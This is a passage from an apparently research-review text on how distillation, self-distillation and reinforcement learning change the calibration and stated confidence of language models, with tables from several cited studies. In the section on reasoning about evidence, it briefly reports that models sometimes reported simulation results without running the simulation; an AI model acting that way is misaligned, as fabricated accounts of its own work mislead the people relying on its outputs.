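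This difference does not show what went wrong in the separate chats. If a model gives an event 62% in one chat and its opposite 41% in another, the total of 103% already allows a Dutch book. Either ordinary random variation between reasoning traces or a lasting contradiction in the model's judgments could produce that total, and the only way to tell which is to ask the questions repeatedly.

### Noise and lasting contradiction

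Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, repeated the questions. The test uses the law of total probability,

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

For example, $X$ might be a claim that a news source has reported, and $z$ might be whether the source is careful or careless. A model sees the source's record and states, in separate sessions, how likely the claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful or careless, and how likely the claim is to be true in each case. Potash compares the model's direct answer with the one the formula gives from its other answers, and measures the gap in log-odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

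Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings. If a model's gap for a question varies between wordings but averages zero, the cause is noise, whereas a gap that stays on one side of zero means the model's judgments contradict each other. The average of three gaps still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that third before estimating the part of the gap that persists across wordings. The first two columns below are Potash's estimates. The last two, calculated from those estimates with the averaging formula, show the typical size of the gap with one wording and with the average of ten.

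| Model | Noise | Lasting gap | One wording | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

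With one wording, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear about equally incoherent. Averaging would reduce GLM's gap to 0.20 but leave Gemini's at 0.32, because more of Gemini's gap is a lasting contradiction. DeepSeek V4-Pro has less noise than either, so averaging would reduce its gap by the smallest proportion. Its judgments agreed almost exactly on most questions but were consistently off on a few. The estimates of the lasting gap are rough, and GLM's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.25.

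The noise figures combine the effect of the wording with that of the sampled trace, because each wording got one answer. Each gap also depends on at least five answers, so a single probability would usually be less noisy than the table suggests.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models, used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900. When the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than about another, its gap was no smaller on average. Potash's models differ in many ways besides their training, so the study cannot show whether distillation affects noise or contradictions.

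### Reasoning about evidence

EvolveCast could not show whether an update was the right size, because nobody knows how much a headline should change a forecast. Filbry and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing worlds where Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Each world has eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt describes how likely each class is to produce each result, and the model has to work out the class of an unknown protein as results come in.

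The researchers tested three models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models' probabilities were almost exact with reasoning on, but soon strayed far from the correct values with it off. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B identified the proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian did. The weights were the same in both modes, so the improvement must come from the reasoning trace. In a harder version, where the correct probabilities have no exact formula, the models identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results without running one. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well on this version once it could run code.

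These problems mostly test calculation, while *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to judgment. It uses about 100,000 cases built from real biological data. Each case has a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. Direct tests support half of the hypotheses.

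Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than always answering 50% would give. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with thinking than without. Igoe and colleagues then trained it in both modes, using a reward based on the Brier score. Both versions improved substantially, and the one that reasoned first ended up slightly worse than the other. Thinking may therefore have helped originally because the model had little practice at stating a probability directly. The same lack of practice may also explain why distilled models give such poor first answers to some everyday questions.

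Igoe and colleagues also compared the change in a model's log-odds after a new result with the change in the actual odds that the hypothesis was right. The slope of this relation, $\beta$, should be 1, and a lower value means the updates are too large. $\beta$ was 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 without thinking, so its updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for the same model after training. Every other model had a slope between these two values.

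EvolveCast's models seemed to react too little, while these models reacted too much. The results are compatible because EvolveCast compared small models with human forecasters after a headline, while this study compared larger models with the truth after experimental results.

Noise could also account for some of the apparent overreaction. If a model's real updates have a variance of $V$ and each reading has an independent error with a variance of $s^2$, both in log-odds, a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of roughly

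$$\beta \approx \frac{V}{V+2s^2}$$

When the noise adds as much variance as the real updates, the slope is 0.5. For noise alone to produce a slope of 0.13, it would have to add almost seven times as much variance as the real updates, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the untrained Qwen3. For the models with slopes nearer to 1, averaging several readings before and after each result would show how much of the overreaction is real.

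## What copying a teacher's traces does to confidence

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's confidence, justified or not. Distilled models copy imperfectly in several ways, most of which should make them overconfident. Researchers have demonstrated some of these effects in trained models, but others remain conjectures.

### What a perfect copy would inherit

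Distillation trains the student to predict text that the teacher sampled. With unlimited samples, the student's average loss on a question $x$ is

$$E_{y \sim T}\bigl[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\bigr] = H(T) + D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions over outputs. $H(T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's outputs, which the student cannot change. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are the same. One trace doesn't reveal how likely the teacher was to write it, but a very large sample does. A student with enough capacity would therefore end up writing every trace as often as the teacher does.

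Such a student would also give each answer as often as the teacher does, with the same stated confidence and token probabilities. If the teacher were right only 60% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, the student would be too.

That conclusion is mathematically certain for a perfect copy, and a simpler kind of distillation shows a similar effect in practice. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), students learned from a teacher's answer probabilities instead of its traces. The teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. The student trained on its probabilities kept much of that overconfidence, with an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. Another student, trained on better-calibrated probabilities that a small network extracted from the teacher's internal activations, had an average confidence of 35.5% and an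 accuracy of 29.4%.

The R1-Distill models are clearly not perfect copies of their teacher. In Zeng and colleagues' SimpleQA results, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average stated confidence of at most 62% for DeepSeek-R1 and probably about 77% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If the 77% estimate is right, the student was more confident than its teacher on questions it knew much less about, which simple copying cannot explain.

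### Keeping only the correct traces

Filtering the training data is one possible cause of overconfidence. DeepSeek's team discarded reasoning samples with wrong answers. If a teacher answers a question correctly in 60% of its traces and the team removes the other 40%, a student that fits the remaining data perfectly will give the right answer every time.

This does no harm on the training question, where the answer is right. But on a new question of the same kind, no filter removes the student's mistakes, and the many hard problems it saw in training all ended in correct answers.

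The filter can also distort stated confidence. Suppose the teacher writes 100 traces and is perfectly calibrated:

| Confidence stated in the trace | Traces written | Correct traces, which the team keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 |

The teacher's average confidence is 60%, the same as its accuracy. In the 60 traces that remain, the average is 75%, because the filter removes most of the traces with low confidence. A student that copied these traces and was right 60% of the time on new questions would be overconfident by 15 points. If it were weaker than its teacher and right only 40% of the time, it would be overconfident by 35 points.

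The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that filtering has this effect on real distilled models is a conjecture. To test it directly, one could train two students on the same questions, one on all the traces and one on only the correct ones, and compare their calibration. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a student of the first type on one DeepSeek-R1 trace for each of 920 AIME problems, including the 14.6% of traces with wrong answers. The student still solved 61.2% of AIME 2024 problems, so filtering is not essential for good accuracy.

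### Claims the student cannot support

A strong teacher's traces also contain facts that the student never learned. Training on these traces teaches the student to state such facts in the teacher's confident tone, and it may then use the same tone when it is only guessing.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* has the best evidence for this effect, because it compares one model before and after distillation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam. They then used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to check whether each step in the written reasoning was factually correct.

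| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Hedging in the trace | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The student's answers became more accurate and better calibrated, but its reasoning became much less accurate. The teacher's steps were wrong only 17.3% of the time, so the student was not just repeating its errors. Within a trace, a hedged step was still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, but the amount of hedging hardly changed, so a reader would have no sign that the overall error rate had risen.

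A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written each one and found the same pattern, with errors in 27.4% before distillation and 40.7% after. The increase remained when the researchers looked only at questions both versions answered correctly. It was smaller for larger students, and a weak student, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after distillation.

The study shows that in medical reasoning, a distilled student can make more false statements without expressing less certainty. The calibration of its confidence in the final answer still improved, and a multiple-choice answer can be right even when the explanation is wrong. A similar increase in false statements, with no drop in certainty, might explain R1-Distill's overconfidence on SimpleQA, where the answer is itself a fact the model has to recall, but this is a conjecture.

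In the same experiment, learning from traces made the model's belief in its answer less settled while it reasoned, and a different starting checkpoint cannot be the reason. In the early-stopping probes, the average answer probability before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation, and the lowest probability partway through fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The distilled model's traces were slightly shorter, so the lower minimum cannot be due to extra readings.

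### Errors that build on each other

During training, the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that never occurred in the teacher's traces, where it is more likely to make another. Even if each step has only an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, about 63% of 100-step traces will contain at least one.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a language model to play a word-guessing game by copying the traces of a program that kept a list of the words still possible. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly dropped the secret word from its list. The program never made this mistake, so its traces contained no examples of recovering from it, and the model repeated one wrong guess until the game ended.

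*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that such errors could also prevent a student from inheriting its teacher's calibration. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher would be too high in situations the teacher could handle but the student cannot. The survey found few studies on this and describes the transfer of calibration to smaller models as largely untested.

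The effect on confidence is a conjecture for long reasoning traces. If it is real, it should increase trace noise, because a mistake would derail some traces for a question and not others. But DeepSeek-R1's traces often include mistakes and their corrections, so models trained on them have had at least some practice at recovering.

### The starting checkpoint

Most comparisons of distilled and instruct models cannot isolate any of these mechanisms, because the student did not start from the instruct model. When both started from the same base model, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did, the measured difference combines the effect of the traces with the effect of instruction tuning:

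$$\text{distilled} - \text{instruct} = (\text{distilled} - \text{base}) - (\text{instruct} - \text{base})$$

Suppose the base model has an ECE of 0.05, the instruct model 0.20 and the distilled model 0.12. The distilled model looks better calibrated than the instruct model by 0.08, even though training on traces raised its ECE by 0.07 from the base model's. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the base and instruct models fits what Kadavath and colleagues found before and after preference tuning.

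This confound affects the main comparisons in both 2025 studies of stated confidence, and in the studies of changed answers and of forecasts after news. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), a paper on rewriting traces to make them harder to learn from, used base and mathematics models as students, as DeepSeek did, but also used one instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A calibration study could use that instruct model too and test it before and after training.

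Even a before-and-after test leaves some ambiguity, because fine-tuning an instruct model on traces may partly undo its preference tuning, which alone could change its confidence. To measure that effect, researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same questions, with short answers instead of traces.

### Hesitant words and internal confidence

Phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I made a mistake" fill the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and its students. They look like signs of uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether they match the model's internal confidence. For each step $s_i$ of a trace, they calculated

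$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

where $D$ is decisiveness, a score from 0 to 1 for how certain the wording sounds, and $C$ is internal confidence on the same scale. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the decisiveness scores, which agreed well with human ratings. For internal confidence, the team used several measures, including the DeepConf score (divided by 8 and capped at 1) and another that combines token probabilities with the network's hidden activations.

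They compared two instruct models with versions that another group had fine-tuned on math and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell lists the instruct model's result first and the tuned version's second.

| Model | Test | Decisiveness | Confidence, hidden activations | Confidence, DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.793, 0.634 | 0.882, 0.881 | 0.775, 0.842 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 0.804, 0.463 | 0.841, 0.888 | 0.739, 0.787 |
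| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.974, 0.750 | 0.943, 0.927 | 0.964, 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SuperGPQA | 0.959, 0.584 | 0.911, 0.925 | 0.909, 0.822 |

The tuned versions sounded much less certain in all four cases, while their internal confidence changed far less. Gani and colleagues conclude that training on traces made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their internal uncertainty. The measure based on hidden activations supports this conclusion, but DeepConf supports it only partly. DeepConf rose for Llama and fell by about 0.09 for Qwen, though Qwen's decisiveness fell two to four times as much.

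The measures of internal confidence have a more basic limitation because they depend on how predictable the text is. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces can be almost certain that the next word is "Wait", so high token probabilities can accompany real uncertainty about the answer. Gani and colleagues also tried a measure based on repeated samples, which checks whether ten new continuations agree with each step. Across their experiments, its correlation with a trace's decisiveness was only 0.10, compared with 0.63 for DeepConf.

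The comparison also leaves out accuracy. If the tuned versions got most of the AIME problems wrong, their hesitant wording might match their results better than the instruct models' assured wording did. The paper says each pair shares the same backbone, but the fine-tuning may not have started from the instruct version, so the confound may remain.

Distillation does not always make a model sound more hesitant. Gani and colleagues found that a distilled 8B model sounded more decisive than Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model trained from the same base, although the distilled model had a lower DeepConf score. On two difficult tests, it was also more decisive than the full DeepSeek-R1 and had higher DeepConf scores, but it was less accurate. This agrees with the SimpleQA results.

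### Where the hesitant words come from

Hu and colleagues traced the hesitant style to the teacher. Their distilled model and DAPO-32B, an RL reasoning model, both started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. On AIME 2024, the distilled model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", while DAPO-32B almost never used them. The distilled model's word frequencies resembled those of DeepSeek-R1, and DAPO-32B's resembled those of the base model.

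The distilled model's answers were nearly twice as long, but length alone can't explain the difference in words that one model hardly ever uses. Since 920 examples were enough to transfer the style, hesitant words are weak evidence that a model is uncertain about a particular question. The habit of changing course appears to transfer too. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps reasoning traces as paths through a tree of partial solutions and reports that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviours.

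Reinforcement learning can make a model's style more hesitant. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, hesitant words became several times more frequent even though it was not imitating a teacher. Hu and colleagues suggest that in smaller models, reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses words the base model already uses, and rarely promotes words the base model hardly uses.

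Copied words can still help a distilled model. When Hu and colleagues blocked the most distinctive ones, the model performed somewhat worse and expressed the same changes of direction in other ways. The wording can also affect stated confidence, since R1-Distill became more overconfident when Yoon and colleagues deleted its hedging phrases.

### A teacher with extra information

*On-policy distillation* deals with compounding errors by training the student on its own output. The student writes a trace, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each step. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt.

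Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the extra information makes the student overconfident. Their proof compares what each of the two can know:

1. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering correctly when it sees only the question $x$. A calibrated student should state this confidence on average.
2. The teacher also sees extra information $z$, which gives it a different chance of success, $\mu_T(x,z)$.
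3. Two different values of $z$ can come with the same question. The student cannot see $z$, so nothing it learns can match the teacher's confidence in both cases. Under squared error, the best it can do is state the average of $\mu_T(x,z)$ over the possible values of $z$.
4. Developers choose $z$ to help the teacher succeed. The average is therefore higher than $\mu(x)$, and a student that learns it will be too confident.

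For example, a student may solve 60% of a set of problems, while the teacher, with the solutions in its prompt, solves 95% and states 95% confidence. The student learns to state 95% too, even though it doesn't have the solutions.

The fourth step is essential. If $z$ only revealed whether the student's attempt would succeed, the teacher would state 100% for 60% of attempts and 0% for the rest. The average would be 60%, so the student would be calibrated. The overconfidence comes from information that always helps. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's filter, which also relied on answers that the student would not have later.

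Zhang and colleagues also prove that the teacher's outputs have lower entropy than the student's, because extra information removes uncertainty. They conclude that the student's probabilities become artificially sharp. This conclusion also depends on the training loss, because a student could learn the average of the teacher's sharp distributions, which need not be sharp. The usual loss does sharpen the student, because it is the *reverse* divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, T)$, which averages the teacher's log-probabilities instead of the probabilities. Suppose the extra information points to answer A 80% of the time and to B otherwise, and the teacher always gives 99% to the indicated answer. The average probability of A is 79%, but the student with the lowest reverse divergence would give it 94%.

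### Confidence after self-distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, on science questions and on problems that require software tools. Each cell gives the average stated confidence and, in brackets, how many points higher it was than accuracy.

| Model | Test | Before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
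| Qwen3-8B | Tools | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B | Science | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B | Tools | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

Average confidence rose in all eight cases, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose even more, so the gap between the two shrank every time, which does not fit the paper's claim that distillation worsened overconfidence. The models were already very overconfident, and self-distillation moved their confidence still closer to 100% on everything.

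When nearly every answer has the same confidence, a user can't use it to tell which answers to trust. On the tool problems, a right answer from Qwen3-8B had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs before SDFT and only 8.5% after. Most of the remaining pairs after SDFT were probably ties, so the drop reflects a loss of information rather than a tendency to rank wrong answers higher.

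Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CaOPD, which keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each training question several times (eight was enough), and a checker marks the answers. If five out of eight are right, the target confidence is 62.5%. CaOPD substitutes this figure for the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's extra information, and training continues as before.

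The method reduced ECE in all four cases when applied to SDFT. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.486 to 0.266 on science questions and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool problems. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 0.429 to 0.176 on science questions and from 0.304 to 0.177 on tool problems. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

These models were still far from calibrated. On tool problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was within one point of its accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues present as a success. But its ECE was 0.228, so it was much too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others. The training target also limits what the model can learn, because it is the success rate for the whole question, and a correct attempt and a failed one get the same figure. CaOPD therefore teaches what Finlay and colleagues call question confidence rather than answer confidence.

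### The cost of removing doubt

Self-distillation can also remove the hesitant wording that students copy from reasoning models. Kim, Luo and colleagues studied this effect in mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, using Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and the distilled R1 model based on Qwen-7B. They varied how much extra information the teacher received and the range of problems in training.

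A teacher with rich information expresses little doubt, so its students wrote shorter traces with fewer expressions of uncertainty. They improved quickly on the kinds of problem they had trained on. But on unfamiliar problems, where it helps to notice a difficulty and change course, performance dropped by up to 40% across the three models.

Kim and colleagues' results indicate that the hesitation in distilled traces can help a model solve problems, even though Gani and colleagues found that it doesn't track the models' token probabilities. Writing "wait, is that right?" makes a check more likely to follow, whatever the token probabilities were. Training a model to sound more decisive might therefore make it worse at reasoning, with no guarantee of better calibration.

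### Distilling the distribution of answers

Ordinary distillation trains the student on individual traces, so the student has to infer how often each answer occurs. In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) supply these frequencies directly. They sample many traces from a model and count the answers. If 60 out of 100 traces give A, 30 give B and 10 give something else, the targets are 60%, 30% and 10%. They then train the same model to write one trace for each of the most common answers in a single output, and train a small added network to predict the percentages.

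This can only work if the frequencies are already good probabilities. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 mathematics problems and found that ECE fell below 0.10 for most of the models with enough traces. Sampling more traces continued to improve calibration after accuracy had stopped rising.

The table gives the ECE of the most probable answer for two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off. In the columns for three and 100 traces, the confidence is the share of traces that agree.

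| Model | Test | One trace | Three traces | Dist2ill, one output | 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 0.833 | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.154 | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 0.768 | 0.341 | 0.281 | 0.119 |

The improvement over one trace looks very large because a single trace always agrees with itself, so its confidence counts as 100% and its ECE is just the error rate. Three traces are a fairer comparison. Dist2ill was slightly better calibrated than three separate traces on both tests, and on MATH-500 the 4B model needed only about half as many tokens. But at least one of its candidates was right on only 79.8% of these problems, compared with 84.4% for three separate traces.

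Neither model was nearly as well calibrated as 100 traces, and both were still badly overconfident on AIME. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to report some of the disagreement among its own traces without being sampled again. Filtering for correct traces removes the information about that disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues got better results on multiple-choice questions, where the student did not have to write a trace. The teacher was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that averages its predictions over several random variations of its weights. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the ECE was 0.164 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.054 for the teacher and 0.048 for the student. Good calibration can evidently pass from teacher to student as well as bad, at least when the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities.

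### Distilling explicit beliefs

Li and colleagues went further and put the teacher's beliefs into the text that the student copies. Their teacher is a program that follows Bayes' rule, rather than a language model. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknowns in the task, asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and updates the distribution after each reply. They used it to work out the wiring of hidden logic circuits, to recommend a film after learning a user's tastes, and to play the word-guessing game.

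The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned either from the teacher's actions alone or from its actions together with a written summary of its beliefs.

| Task | Before training | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

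Written beliefs helped greatly on the two tasks where the student had to combine many replies into a decision, but made little difference on the circuits, where the replies already contain most of the solution. The beliefs the student wrote were also mostly accurate. In the word game, more than 99% of its judgments about which words remained possible were correct.

This is evidence that a language model can learn to track uncertainty by imitation, but it is not a test of calibration in the usual sense. Li and colleagues measured how close the student's beliefs were to the correct Bayesian ones, and some of those beliefs were single best estimates with no range. When the student's list of possible words was wrong, its output did not indicate that the list might be unreliable.

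A more accurate teacher did not always produce a better student either. When Li and colleagues replaced the teacher's approximate updates on the circuit task with exact ones, the success rate of students that copied only actions fell from 92.0% to 64.3%. Students trained on two of the tasks also did no better than the original model on the third.

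## What reinforcement learning does to confidence

RL reasoning models learn from their own attempts, so they do not simply copy a teacher's confidence. Training with a right-or-wrong reward still tends to push their stated confidence towards 100%. Accuracy usually rises enough to improve calibration on the kind of question used in training, but on unfamiliar questions it changes much less and calibration gets worse. A reward that takes stated confidence into account corrects much of the miscalibration but sometimes lowers accuracy.

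### A reward that ignores confidence

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a checker gives an output 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states it with 99% confidence or 10%, and "I don't know" also scores 0. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer.

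The reward also changes how often the model gives each answer. Some versions of RLVR include a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - b\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the highest score is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z(x)}$$

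where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds of a right answer therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/b}$. Take $b = 0.5$ and a question that the starting model answers correctly in 70% of its traces. The factor is about 7.4, so the odds rise from 2.3 to 17.2, and the share of right answers rises to 94.5%.

On that question, the change is an improvement. But training might also teach the model to give its most common answer more often in general. On new questions, this answer might have a 70% share and be right 70% of the time. If its share rises to 94.5% and its accuracy stays at 70%, the model becomes overconfident by almost 25 points, and the Brier score of the share worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. This result does not follow from the formula alone. It assumes that the increase in share carries over to new questions and the gain in accuracy does not.

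Many teams now leave the penalty out, so the amount of sharpening depends on how long they train. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate one small update as multiplying a trace's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a right-or-wrong reward, twenty such updates with $\eta = 0.1$ would change the odds by as much as in the example above.

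Without a term that encourages variety, any mixture of correct traces earns the full reward, and every such mixture gives the right answer a probability of 1 on the training questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) overstate this result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they claim that every best solution puts all the probability on a single trace.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

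In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what RLVR does to stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The training format did not include a confidence rating, so at test time they added a sentence to the end of the output to elicit one from 0 to 100.

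Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model's error rate was also 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, so it almost certainly stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration therefore holds only for unfamiliar questions.

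Three later studies allow the same comparison. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical and eight general datasets. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Finlay and colleagues also trained a 7B and a 30B model from Cohere on mathematics.

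Each cell below gives the result before and then after RLVR. Familiar questions are of the kind used in training. For unfamiliar questions, the results from Finlay and colleagues are averages over their three tests.

| Study and model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 |
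| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 59.3%, 64.2% | 0.34, 0.32 | 45.4%, 43.9% | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2%, 56.9% | 0.54, 0.40 | 43.5%, 47.6% | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 55.6%, 66.6% | 0.42, 0.32 | 51.4%, 47.2% | 0.34, 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.2%, 59.5% | 0.63, 0.35 | 46.0%, 40.5% | 0.44, 0.53 |
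| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 76.1%, 78.9% | 0.21, 0.21 | 34.6%, 36.0% | 0.47, 0.57 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 75.1%, 83.3% | 0.14, 0.16 | 36.7%, 40.8% | 0.48, 0.59 |

ECE rose on unfamiliar questions in all eight rows. On familiar ones it fell in six rows, and the two exceptions came from the models that were already the most accurate. The sum of accuracy and ECE, again used as a rough estimate of average confidence, rose by 3 to 15 points on unfamiliar questions in every row, whether accuracy rose or fell. This fits the idea that sharpening carries over further than accuracy does, although the simple model describes the share of answers and these studies measured stated confidence.

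R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only R1-Distill model in the table. In mathematics, its ECE fell because it became 26 points more accurate. On unfamiliar questions, it became less accurate and worse calibrated, and its AUROC dropped from 0.61 to 0.52. Its initial accuracy of 33% in mathematics is surprisingly low for a model trained on long mathematical traces. A length limit or a new output format may have lowered that score, in which case part of the later gain came from learning the format.

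### Why Zeng and colleagues found an improvement

Zeng and colleagues found the opposite on factual questions, where two RL reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than the distilled models they came from. The results may conflict partly because the researchers asked for confidence in different ways. Zeng and colleagues' prompt asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence together, so a model could reason about its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had to add a number to a finished answer. When they prompted it to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's without such an analysis.

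The starting points also differed. Zeng and colleagues' two models had already learned from traces and were very overconfident about facts before reinforcement learning, which left more room for improvement. But one of them improved a lot and the other very little, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started the same way, got worse. These three models had different training data, and they are too few to show which training details matter.

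### Token probabilities under RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and its average token-level confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper defines this confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in the output, but that product would be close to zero for any long solution, so the team probably used some kind of average over tokens. If so, the rise means that the text became more predictable, which is weak evidence about the model's confidence in its answer.

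They also measured overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Over five mathematics tests, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token-level confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under the printed formula, the measure cannot exceed ECE, but the ECE of token-level confidence after training was only 0.248, so the team must have used a different formula.

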